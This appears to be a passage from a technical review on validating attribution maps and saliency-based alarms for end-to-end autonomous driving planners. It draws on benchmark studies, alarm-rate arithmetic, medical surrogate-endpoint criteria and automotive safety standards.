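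In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe planners that still "drive by inertia", continuing the car's present motion when the scene calls for something else. They built AdaptiveAD, which makes one plan from the scene without the car's motion and another mainly from the motion, then combines the two. To measure dependence on speed, they fed false speeds to AdaptiveAD and to their own reimplementation of VAD. The table shows each planner's distance error on nuScenes and the share of Bench2Drive routes it completed successfully in closed loop.

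| Speed given to the planner | VAD: error | VAD: success | AdaptiveAD: error | AdaptiveAD: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.61 m | 16.9% | 0.47 m | 19.2% |
| Half | 3.05 m | 13.2% | 2.41 m | 16.4% |
| One and a half times | 3.22 m | 7.3% | 2.74 m | 9.5% |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 3.5% | 4.08 m | 5.8% |

When the speed input is set to zero, VAD loses about 80% of its successes and AdaptiveAD about 70%, so the new design reduces the dependence on speed without removing it. But depending on speed isn't a fault in itself. If a car were travelling steadily at 5 metres per second and its speedometer showed half that, a careful driver who believed the speedometer would plan a path 4.4 metres off on average over three seconds. That is a larger error than either planner made when given half the true speed. A stricter test would keep the speed correct and put something in the road that makes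 it wrong to continue. Tang and colleagues show one such scene, in which VAD plans a path into a stopped vehicle and AdaptiveAD steers around it, but one scene can't show how common the failure is.

How much a map helps depends on which cue the planner relies on. If the planner relies on a dashboard light, a faithful map marks the light and an engineer will probably see the problem at once. No map over camera pixels can show that a planner relies on its speed input. Other cues appear on the map but look reasonable. For example, a planner may stop at junctions only because the car ahead stops. Its map marks the car ahead, as a good planner's map often would, so the mistake becomes visible only at a red light with no car in front.

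### Can people find a false cue they don't know about?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied whether people can use attribution maps to find a cue that nobody has told them about. They planted false cues in the training images of classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The cues were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to one class.

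Adebayo and colleagues checked that a network had learned a cue by adding the cue to images of other classes and counting how often the network switched to the linked class. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. They then scored how similar each map was to an ideal map that marked only the cue. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

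For the tag in dog photographs, maps of spurious networks, which relied on the tag, scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the attribution method. Maps of normal networks, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81. With plain gradients, the normal networks scored higher (0.76 against 0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't tell whether the network relied on it. The gap between spurious and normal networks was larger for hand X-rays, and none of the methods reliably revealed the background blur.

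In the second part, 200 people rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew that the network might rely on a false cue. The attribution maps came from SmoothGrad, the method ThirdEye uses. TCAV, another method in the study, measures how much a network relies on concepts that the user names in advance. The control group saw only the network's predictions. The table gives median ratings.

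| What participants saw | Normal network, not warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who got no warning rated the spurious network 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without them, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these participants did not clearly reject the network. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected it. For attribution maps, the researchers advise starting from a suspected cue and examining images that contain it, but this is little help with a hazard or cue that nobody suspects.

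Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts from a map whether the network behind it relies on a false cue. For each false cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 normal networks, all on simple computer-drawn shapes. The classifier learned from maps of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on maps of the other 30. With Integrated Gradients, it was right 72–83% of the time on one set of images and 99–100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

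On the second set, the classifier was almost always right, even for images from unrelated classes with no false cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would let a person identify the network as spurious. They also constructed artificial maps that marked exactly what each network should use, and a classifier given these maps did no better than chance on images of this kind. The real maps must therefore contain traces of the training beyond the location of the cue.

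The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Maps can contain information that people can't see, but the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same false cue, so the cue was unknown only in that nobody had described it. Doing the same for a driving planner would mean training many copies with and without a known fault. That would be expensive, and the classifier might still not recognise a different fault. Both studies also used image classifiers, so neither shows how well engineers could find false cues in a planner's maps.

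### Removing one object at a time

Researchers can score a map or a similar method against a hazard when the hazard is already known. Most of this work uses systems that recognise risk or predict accidents but do not plan a path. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a network on about one second of front-camera video to predict whether the human driver would go or stop, where "stop" also included yielding and steering around something. When the network predicted "stop", they removed one vehicle or pedestrian at a time, ran the network again, and identified the cause as the object whose removal most raised the "go" score.

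This necessity test removes whole objects, using a better method than painting them grey. The network uses partial convolutions, a technique from image repair that skips the hidden pixels and computes features from the rest. Li, Chan and Chen also trained it on altered scenes. Whenever the human had driven on, they removed a random object and kept the label "go", assuming the driver would have continued without it too. The table shows how often the method picked out the object that annotators gave as the driver's reason, counting a match when the two boxes overlapped by more than half.

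| Reason for the driver's action | Test frames | Without altered training scenes | With altered training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 31.6% | 47.1% |
| Congestion | 99 | 91.9% | 92.9% |

The method is nearly always right in congestion, where the cause is usually the car directly ahead, but it identifies the crossing pedestrian in only about a third of frames. When it misses the pedestrian, the network may have relied on the pedestrian without the method detecting it, or the network may have predicted "stop" for another reason, such as the crossing itself. In the second case, the method correctly identifies what the network used but is still counted as wrong, because the annotators were judging the human's reasons.

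Li, Chan and Chen give an example of a label that removal can't reproduce. A car waits behind another at a red light, and the annotators name the car ahead as the cause. Removing that car doesn't change the prediction, because the light is still red. A more serious gap is that the method can't identify hazards the network fails to respond to, because the search for a cause starts only after the network predicts "stop". If the network misses a pedestrian and predicts "go", no search runs.

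*RiskBench* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten ways of identifying hazards in the CARLA simulator. Two people acted out each scripted encounter, one driving the test car and the other playing the hazard, so the researchers knew which object was dangerous. They varied the weather, light and traffic to produce 6,916 scenarios, of which 1,689 were for testing. The table shows five of the methods. The F1 score weights precision and recall equally and covers all the scenarios that contain a hazard.

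| Method | Precision, collisions | Recall, collisions | False alarms, harmless scenarios | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object within 10 metres | 69.3% | 62.4% | 15.2% | 53.6 |
| Network trained on the true hazards | 87.3% | 64.6% | 5.1% | 48.6 |
| Object removal | 76.8% | 20.7% | 4.7% | 33.4 |
| Object with the most attention | 74.4% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 16.6 |
| Random object | 19.2% | 49.8% | 80.8% | 15.1 |

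Object removal found the hazard twice as often as attention in the collision scenarios, which supports testing directly what a network depends on. But a rule that flags everything within 10 metres had the best overall score, even with about three times as many false alarms in harmless scenarios. When removal or attention flagged an object in a collision scenario, it was right about three-quarters of the time, but both methods missed most of the hazards. Both flag an object only if the network first predicts that something will influence the car's behaviour, so many of the misses were probably hazards the network overlooked. A different alarm threshold could change the balance between misses and false alarms, but it couldn't recover hazards that had no effect on the network.

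Kung and colleagues also propose a measure of how identifying the wrong hazard affects a planner's driving. They hide every object except the one a method has flagged, then let the planner drive. If the method flagged the wrong object, the real hazard is hidden and the planner may pass much closer to it. The score is the relative change in the closest distance to the hazard, so a drop from 4 metres to 1 metre gives 0.75. The measure assumes that the planner would avoid the hazard if every object were visible. If it wouldn't, hiding the hazard leaves the distance unchanged, and the wrong identification scores 0, as if it were harmless.

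### Comparing maps with where people look

Attribution maps can also be compared with recorded human gaze, which doesn't require scripted hazards. Karim, Li and Qin (2021), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, trained a network to predict from dashcam video whether an accident would happen soon, but not to control a car. They compared its Grad-CAM maps with the gaze of 12 people who imagined they were driving while watching 100 five-second videos, half of which contained a crash.

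Their main score, normalised scanpath saliency, is the average map value at the places people looked, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $F$ is the set of pixels people looked at, $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, and $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the map. A map unrelated to gaze scores about zero. Grad-CAM scored 1.23 on the crash videos and 0.50 on the normal ones. EigenCam, the method Mirzaie and Rosenhahn used for their retrained planner, scored 0.10 and 0.04.

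Karim and colleagues suggest that the maps spread out when there is little danger, while people always look somewhere. But in dashcam video, traffic and drivers' gaze both tend to be near the middle of the picture, so a fixed bright spot there would also get a positive score. They don't report how high that score would be. They also call gaze an imperfect reference, since people look at one place at a time and can miss something critical.

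Agreement with gaze is evidence that a map is plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to a person. It is not evidence that the map is faithful to what the network used, because gaze recordings contain no information about the network. Suppose most of the crash videos in a training set came from one brand of camera that prints the date in a corner, and the network learned to use the date. A faithful map would highlight the corner and score badly because viewers look at the cars, while a map that highlighted cars regardless of what the network used would score well. Karim and colleagues prefer Grad-CAM to EigenCam because it agrees better with gaze, but choosing a method on this basis could mean choosing one that hides such faults.

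Human gaze can still be a useful outside source of knowledge about hazards. If all 12 viewers watched a cyclist and a faithful map gave her no weight, an engineer would have good reason to examine that scene. Gaze can also help in training, where *GABRIL* (2025) uses it to make imitating networks less prone to causal confusion. But once a network has been trained to follow human gaze, some agreement between the two is expected and is little evidence that the network drives more safely.

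### Heatmaps from a collision predictor

The largest of these tests against marked hazards used BADAS-2.0, a collision predictor from the dashcam company Nexar. The model estimates the probability that the filming car will be in a collision, but doesn't plan a path. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) produce a heatmap by averaging the model's attention weights from several late layers, with recent frames counting more. They then check, on 1,894 clips, whether the heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside a box that annotators drew around the danger. The next table shows how often it does, alongside each model's F1 score for predicting collisions on 888 separate clips of rare situations, such as animals on the road or snow.

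| Model | Parameters | Brightest pixel in the danger box | F1 for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 300 million | 49.8% | 0.875 |
| BADAS-2.0 | 300 million | 52.4% | 0.964 |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash | 86 million | 72.1% | 0.938 |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite | 22 million | 69.8% | 0.927 |

All four models do much better than chance, since a random pixel would fall in the box 11.5% of the time, although a fairer baseline would be always guessing the most common position of a danger. Among these models, heatmap accuracy is a poor guide to collision prediction. The best predictor misses the box in nearly half of the clips, while the two smaller models locate the danger far more often but predict collisions slightly less well. Prediction improved a lot from BADAS-1.0 to BADAS-2.0, but localisation hardly changed.

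Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute the smaller models' sharper heatmaps to their early training on 2.25 million driving videos without labels. The choice of layers may also contribute, since the heatmaps use layers 12 to 20 of the large models' 24 layers and layers 8 to 12 of Flash. According to the abstract, the heatmaps show which parts of the scene drive each prediction. But Goldshmidt and colleagues don't hide those parts to see whether the prediction changes, and in the closing section they call the heatmaps a "post-hoc proxy". All the clips in the pointing test contain a danger. Without similar clips that end safely, the test can't show whether the heatmap picks out the pedestrian who is about to step into the road or would mark any pedestrian in view.

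## What evidence would establish validity?

The evidence needed to validate attribution maps depends on their use, so no single experiment could validate them for every purpose. Four uses are realistic. An engineer can look at the maps to find bugs, or use an attribution statistic to choose which recorded scenes to review. A car could raise alarms based on the statistic while driving. A manufacturer could cite the statistic in a safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough.

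| Use | Cost of a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | An engineer's time | A separate test confirms each suspected bug |
| Choosing scenes to review | Reviewers' time, and failures nobody looks at | More failures found per hour than with simpler ways of sorting |
| Raising alarms | A crash without warning, or needless braking | Few misses and few false alarms in closed loop, early enough to act |
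| Supporting a safety case | An unsafe car on public roads | A tested limit on the remaining risk from each type of hazard |

### Finding bugs and choosing scenes

To be useful for finding bugs, an attribution map only has to suggest faults that someone can check in another way. If a map highlights a billboard whenever the car brakes, an engineer can edit the billboard out of the images and run the planner again. The edited run shows whether the billboard causes the braking, whether or not the map was faithful. If one suggestion in five is a real bug and each check takes ten minutes, finding a bug takes less than an hour on average.

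A fair study of whether attribution maps help engineers find faults would plant faults in several planners, give maps to half of the engineers, and count the real and imagined faults each group reports. The engineers shouldn't know which faults to expect. When Adebayo and colleagues planted false cues in image classifiers, users who had attribution maps but no warning about the cues did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers. Even a good result would show only that maps help people find faults, because a planner could still have faults that engineers missed.

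To be useful for choosing which scenes to review, a statistic must find failures faster than simpler methods. Random selection is the weakest comparison. Sorting scenes by speed or by the sharpness of the planned turn is a better one. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the scenes ranked as safe. Otherwise they can't tell how many failures the statistic missed, and may conclude that all failures look like the ones it finds.

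The maps also have to be worth their computing time. At 21 minutes per map, mapping 10,000 UniAD plans would take about 3,500 machine-hours, while a person spending one minute on each plan would take 167 hours. Computer time is much cheaper than an engineer's, so the maps could still be worthwhile, but a study should report both the machine-hours and the person's hours.

### What an alarm would do

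An illustration shows how the AUROC of about 0.77 for predicted collisions would translate into alarms. Suppose a planner makes 10,000 plans, of which 100 lead to a collision. Suppose also that the risk scores of safe and colliding plans both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The AUROC then determines the distance $d$ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.77) \approx 1.04$$

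Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of values below a given point. A threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average safe plan gives false alarms on 5% of safe plans. The same threshold is only 0.60 standard deviations above the average colliding plan, so 27% of colliding plans exceed it. The alarm catches about 27 colliding plans and gives 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in 19 is correct. The next table shows the results at other thresholds.

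| False-alarm rate | Collisions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 1 in 11 |
| 5% | 27 | 495 | 1 in 19 |
| 20% | 58 | 1,980 | 1 in 35 |
| 59% | 90 | about 5,900 | 1 in 66 |

At two plans per second, 10,000 plans cover 83 minutes of driving. With the 5% threshold, a false alarm would sound every ten seconds on average, although many would merge into longer alarms. Catching 90 of the 100 collisions with a false-alarm rate of 1% would require an AUROC of about 0.995, and slightly more than half of the alarms would still be false.

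The assumption of normal distributions is crude, but it can be checked against the results for large trajectory errors. It predicts, from the AUROCs for the worst tenth of plans, that flagging 5% of all plans would find 25% of that tenth on BridgeAD, 22% on UniAD and 20% on GenAD. Yang and colleagues found 17%, 22% and 20%. The assumption of 100 collisions favors the alarm more, because a planner that crashed every 50 seconds would not be deployed.

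The same 522 alarms would be quite useful to a reviewer. A random 522 plans would contain about five collisions, while the flagged ones contain 27. This fivefold gain costs the reviewer some wasted time. In a moving car, each false alarm makes the car or its driver do something, and that can cause a crash. If every correct alarm prevents its collision, the alarm reduces the number of crashes only when

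$$q < \frac{p\,s}{(1-p)\,f}$$

where $q$ is the chance that a false alarm causes a crash, $p$ is the share of plans that lead to a collision, $s$ is the share of those that the alarm catches, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. In the illustration, $q$ has to stay below about 1 in 18. If only one plan in 100,000 leads to a collision, which is still one for every 14 hours of driving, the limit drops to about 1 in 18,000.

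Several plans precede each crash, so an alarm could average their scores. Averaging six plans would raise the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.96 if their scores were independent, but the scores of neighbouring plans are probably far from independent, so the gain would be much smaller. Averaging over three seconds also delays the alarm. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that handing control back to a human driver usually takes a few seconds, so a correct alarm one second before impact would come too late.

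Attribution alarms may work better for narrower tasks. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe such an alarm for traffic-sign recognition, which measures how far each new saliency map is from a stored map for that type of sign. All stop signs look alike, so it is reasonable to expect similar maps, but no stored map could represent every correct left turn in a city. Their 2024 review found no interpretable monitors for end-to-end systems, although ThirdEye is arguably one for lane keeping.

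### A validation study in four steps

Before the test, the researchers should publish every choice that could change the result: the formula of the statistic, the attribution method with its baseline value and patch size, whether high or low values indicate danger, the alarm threshold, and the definition of a failure. The concentration hypothesis already predicts the direction for each statistic, although the tables of Yang and colleagues don't show whether it is right. The researchers should also define the time window exactly, since ThirdEye's precision fell sharply in a later study that counted seconds differently.

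The best single statistic differed between planners, so a fixed formula might fail on a new planner even if the general idea is sound. In that case, the researchers could instead use a fixed procedure for setting the weights. For example, they could fit the weights on the first 100 drives of any new planner, then freeze them and test on later drives.

The second step is a closed-loop test on planners, cities and weather that were not used to choose the statistic. A preliminary test could use existing data. The nuScenes drives come from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. Fitting the weights in one city and testing them in the other would need no new maps and would show whether the score depends on local road layout.

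In closed-loop tests, the alarm should first run without affecting the car. If the car brakes at every alarm and no crash follows, nobody can tell whether the alarm prevented a crash or was false. Once this first test has established how often the alarm is right, researchers can run each scene twice, once with the car responding to the alarm and once without. Comparing the runs shows whether the alarm makes driving safer, accounting for any crashes that needless braking causes.

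The study needs roughly 300 independent failures to estimate a catch rate of about 27% to within five percentage points. If a planner rarely crashes, the researchers will have to test it on scenes that provoke failures, which makes failures far more common than they are on the road. The catch rate and false-alarm rate may carry over to ordinary driving, but the share of alarms that are right will not, so the researchers have to recalculate it using the failure rate of ordinary driving.

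The third step compares the statistic with simpler signals: the car's speed, the length and curvature of the planned path, and a direct measure of uncertainty such as disagreement within an ensemble. It measures how many more failures an alarm catches, at the same false-alarm rate, when the statistic is added to these signals. If the simpler signals catch 60 of 100 failures and adding the maps raises this to 62, the maps add very little, however good their own AUROC is. If adding them raises it to 75, the gain might justify research into a faster method, even if the maps are slow to compute.

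The last step is to report misses by type of hazard, because the total can hide large differences. An alarm that catches 27 of 100 collisions might catch 25 of 50 with stopped cars but only 2 of 50 with pedestrians. Each group also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If an alarm catches 5 of 20 pedestrian collisions, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 9% to 49%. Even if an alarm misses none, it takes about 60 collisions to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%.

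### Changing what the planner relies on

A statistic could pass all four steps because of something nobody measured. If narrow reliance causes failures, changing the planner's reliance should change both the statistic and the failure rate. Researchers can change reliance by covering part of the view, removing an object or retraining the planner.

Covering part of the view would test the concentration hypothesis directly. The researchers would pair moments that have similar speed, manoeuvre and traffic but different entropy, then add dirt to the lens and let the planner keep driving. Suppose 3% of runs fail in both groups with a clean lens. If dirt raises this to 10% in the low-entropy group but only 4% in the high-entropy group, the low-entropy plans are more fragile. The dirt should look realistic and be placed at random, because covering the regions that the map ranks highest would mostly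 repeat the masking that produced the map.

Removing an object is a more specific test. If a planner seems to follow the truck ahead instead of the lane lines, a simulator can test this by redrawing the scene without the truck. But this also changes the danger, because the car can no longer hit it. A fair comparison would remove a similar vehicle, in a similar position, that the planner did not rely on.

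Retraining tests whether a lasting change in which cues a planner relies on makes it safer. One group of planners could get extra training on images with individual cues removed at random. A second group would need the same amount of extra training on unaltered images, because extra training alone could change both the maps and the driving. Each group needs several planners, because two training runs can differ by chance.

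If retraining changes the statistic but not the failure rate, improving the statistic is a poor way to make the planner safer, though the statistic might still work as a warning sign. If failures become rarer while the statistic stays the same, it doesn't capture whatever reduced them. A causal link becomes plausible when larger changes in the statistic accompany larger changes in the failure rate, across several strengths of retraining and several kinds of scene.

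Some failures don't depend on which parts of the image the planner relies on. If an icy road looks wet, the images, the attribution map and all three statistics are the same as on a wet road until the car starts to slide. A study should include a few such cases to show which risks the statistics can't detect.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the outcome they care about is rare or slow to appear. In a heart drug trial, they may measure blood pressure or heart rhythm instead of waiting for deaths. These substitutes are called surrogate endpoints, and a strong correlation with the real outcome isn't enough to validate them.

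The heart drugs encainide and flecainide are a well-known example of treatments that improved a surrogate but killed patients. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo. By the final report in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

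The statistician Ross Prentice proposed four criteria for a surrogate in 1989. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, and let $f$ stand for a probability distribution:

$$f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S), \qquad f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$$

$$f(T \mid S) \neq f(T), \qquad f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must be associated with the outcome. The fourth and strictest criterion is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. Heartbeat regularity failed this criterion as a surrogate for the heart drugs, because patients with equally regular heartbeats were in more danger if they were taking the drugs.

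For a planner, the treatment could be retraining, the surrogate could be an attribution statistic, and the outcome could be a failure. In the invented example below, the statistic classifies plans as risky or normal.

| Planner | Plans rated risky | Failures among risky plans | Failures among normal plans | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Retrained, version A | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1.3% |
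| Retrained, version B | 10% | 8% | 1.5% | 2.15% |

Both retrained versions halve the share of risky plans. In version A, this accounts for the whole drop in the failure rate, so the fourth criterion holds. Version B fails more often than the original despite the same reduction in risky plans. Within each planner, however, risky plans fail at least four times as often as normal ones.

The statistic could therefore warn of failures in version B even though it is misleading as a measure of progress. For use in a runtime monitor, it has to meet only the third criterion, association with failure, as long as the association is strong enough and stays stable. The fourth matters when a developer uses the statistic to choose between two versions of a planner, or trains a planner to improve the statistic. Training makes this criterion especially hard to meet, because it may improve the statistic by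 changing the planner's maps without making the planner drive any better.

The fourth criterion is hard to prove even in medicine, because it requires that there be no leftover effect, and a small trial can easily miss one. Researchers therefore also combine many trials and check whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. The equivalent for planners would be a set of retraining experiments, each reporting its change in the statistic and in the failure rate. Planner research has the advantage that a simulator can run the same scene with both the original and the retrained planner, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and go without it.

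### Near misses and crashes

Closed-loop studies may still produce too few crashes, so they will often count near misses. Traffic researchers have long used near misses to study dangerous junctions, and one common measure is post-encroachment time. If a car reaches a spot on the crossing 0.8 seconds after a pedestrian leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, and a time of zero means they collide.

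One way to validate a near-miss measure is to count near misses at many junctions and check whether the junctions with more of them also have more recorded crashes. Another is to fit a statistical curve to the smallest gaps at each junction and extend it to a gap of zero to predict the number of crashes per year. Researchers then compare that prediction with police records. The records leave out many minor crashes, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the near-miss measure is wrong.

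The relationship between near-crashes and crashes also depends on the type of crash. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study (2006) recorded ordinary American drivers for about a year. It counted 380 near-crashes and 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, or about 25 near-crashes for each crash. For single-vehicle incidents, such as leaving the road, it counted 48 near-crashes and 24 crashes, or two for each crash. If a planner study added up all near-crashes, those with a vehicle ahead would dominate the total, and an alarm could score well while missing most departures from the road.

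Near misses are themselves a surrogate for crashes, so an attribution statistic that predicts near misses is a surrogate for a surrogate. Ye and colleagues tested the first link in such a chain by comparing rule-based attributions with risk later in the same simulated run. The second link, from simulated near misses to real crashes, needs separate evidence for each type of hazard.

### What the standards and regulations require

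The car safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken circuit, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a planner that overlooks a cyclist. Kuznietsov and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard, but doesn't specify them for AI functions. An AUROC pooled over all collisions would not meet this requirement, because it sets no limit for any particular hazard.

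ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. According to the document, uses of AI vary too much for detailed requirements that define an acceptably low risk, and it focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project. It includes sections on metrics and thresholds and on safety measures during operation. It also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so it would probably cover an alarm that learned its weights from recorded errors.

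An August 2024 draft from ISO lists "attention or saliency maps" in an annex of example measures. They appear under training, and monitoring has a separate heading. The annex is informative, so it imposes no requirements. This placement fits using the maps to find bugs during development better than using them to trigger alarms on the road.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives example numerical requirements for a network that detects traffic signs. Hawkins starts from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, then accounts for the car's speed, its braking distance and how many chances it has to see each sign. From these, Hawkins concludes that the network must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins also limits false detections,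 because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. An attribution alarm that triggers braking would need limits on both misses and false alarms too.

The American standard UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly. UL, its publisher, says the standard lists topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing and metrics, but sets no pass/fail criteria. According to the OECD catalogue of AI tools, it also sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't mandate any specific technology. A developer can therefore include attribution maps or leave them out, but has to justify whatever evidence the safety case uses.

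International rules now follow a similar approach. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation, numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs describes the draft as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. In-service monitoring tracks a whole fleet's performance after approval, which is a separate task from a runtime monitor's.

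A parallel UN technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A sensible validation study would follow the same order, with simulator results as only the first step. Guidance on what evidence will satisfy the two regulations was still in draft in mid-2026, and a further review was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

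The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles cover safety management and reports from cars in service. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and in 2021 the federal regulator NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Such reports could eventually help researchers check simulated near misses against real crashes.

To use an attribution alarm in a safety case, a manufacturer would have to defend the evidence, the inference drawn from it and the assumptions behind it, which the example argument in ISO's draft treats separately. Suppose the claim is that the alarm catches at least 80% of imminent collisions with pedestrians. The evidence would be a closed-loop study with enough pedestrian collisions to test that claim. The inference would be that the result holds on the road because the simulator's images and pedestrians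 are realistic enough. One assumption would be that the planner in the car is the one that was tested. A software update would break that assumption, and ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this with a section on revalidating and reapproving a system after retraining.
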